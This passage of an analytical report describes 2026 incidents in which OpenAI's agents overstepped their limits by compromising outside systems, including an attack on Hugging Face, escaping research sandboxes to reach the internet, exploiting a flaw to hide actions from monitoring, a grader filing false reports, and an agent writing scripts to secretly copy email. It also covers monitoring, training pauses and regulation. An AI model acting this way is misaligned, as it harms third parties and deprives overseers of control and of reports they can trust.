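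Public release probably helped produce safeguards. OpenAI's customers use its agents inside a scaffold with standing instructions, and OpenAI had also built automated checks on what agents do. It had left these protections out of the July tests. After the attack, it measured how often a model tried to compromise surrounding systems on the same kind of task, and found that ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and instructions could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. This is OpenAI's own result on one kind of test. OpenAI might have built the same protections without customers, but having a product gave it a strong reason to, and it evidently felt less need for them in its own laboratory.

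A ban on developing agents would have prevented all of these incidents, but it would also have prevented people from learning from them. OpenAI believes that its agents' habit of contacting each other grew out of training some of them to work in teams, and it could not have learned this from chatbots.

### What changed and what is binding

OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought in all training and testing that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor raises a very serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, an expense that suggests the company is not doing it only to look careful.

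On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules, which would have called for tighter security even without the incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described the measures as part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. Astra's rating also explains the limits on its advanced cybersecurity features more directly than the incidents do. A warning from internal tests did stop the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

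OpenAI can reverse any of these decisions, and can largely reverse its agreement to let in four outside organisations. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs of sabotage by models, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Outside scrutiny has already proved useful in a trial review, where METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every such flaw in its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified that.

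Governments have mostly made promises. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press describes in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A few days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Australia plans an AI safety law for 2027.

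New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, becomes binding on 1 January 2027. Mondaq reported in April that the state had finalised it, so it can't be a response to an attack in July. California's lawsuit could produce binding rules sooner, because the state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI replies that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

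These events are somewhat encouraging. The incidents did limited damage, OpenAI made real sacrifices to prevent more of them, and if agents had been put off until 2028, the same failures might have first appeared in much stronger models. The timing is less encouraging. OpenAI made its biggest changes after its agents had broken into another company, although its staff had seen the same behaviour more than six weeks earlier. It started releasing Astra on 3 September, 52 days after the attack ended and a week before it told Australia about the Medicare incident.

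So the early failures were warnings, but OpenAI acted on this scale only after they had become an attack on somebody else. Fortunately, that attack did fairly little damage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, points out that a similar loss of control could easily occur in financial markets, where waiting to respond until outsiders are harmed would allow far more damage.

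### Two short pauses

OpenAI's pauses are the closest thing in 2026 to a deliberate delay of agency. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that run started on 28 August.

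Smaller training runs and tests continued during the August pause, and OpenAI did not announce any halt to the initial training of models on text. If that training went on as usual, the pause was a small-scale version of the disputed policy, because work on agency partly stopped while the underlying models could still improve.

The September pause was shorter and seems to have been broader. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which puts the start at 20 September. The public first heard of the pause on 25 September and did not learn that it had ended until 23 October, so for about three weeks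 anyone outside the company who was relying on the pause for extra time was mistaken.

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before resuming training. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so other companies benefited too. This is good evidence that a short delay can allow useful safety work. But agents did much of that work, and a strict ban on agency would have prevented it.

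The pauses were too short to show whether agents improved unusually fast afterward. If potential ability doubles every six months, as in the earlier calculation, it grows by about 5% in two weeks and 4% in 11 days. A one-hour time horizon would become 63 minutes during the August pause, a change too small to distinguish from the ordinary difference between one model and the next.

OpenAI already suspected on 7 August that Astra had reached its Critical level, so the model had much of its ability before the largest training run restarted. Its release soon after the August pause therefore does not show a jump in ability.

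OpenAI used the 11-day pause to improve containment, but it has reported further misbehaviour since training resumed. The grader that tried to file false reports did so five days after the restart. On 18 November the company disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects the cause may be training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

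The pauses also provide little evidence of how long catching up would take after a long freeze, because OpenAI kept its staff, training environments and newest agents throughout.
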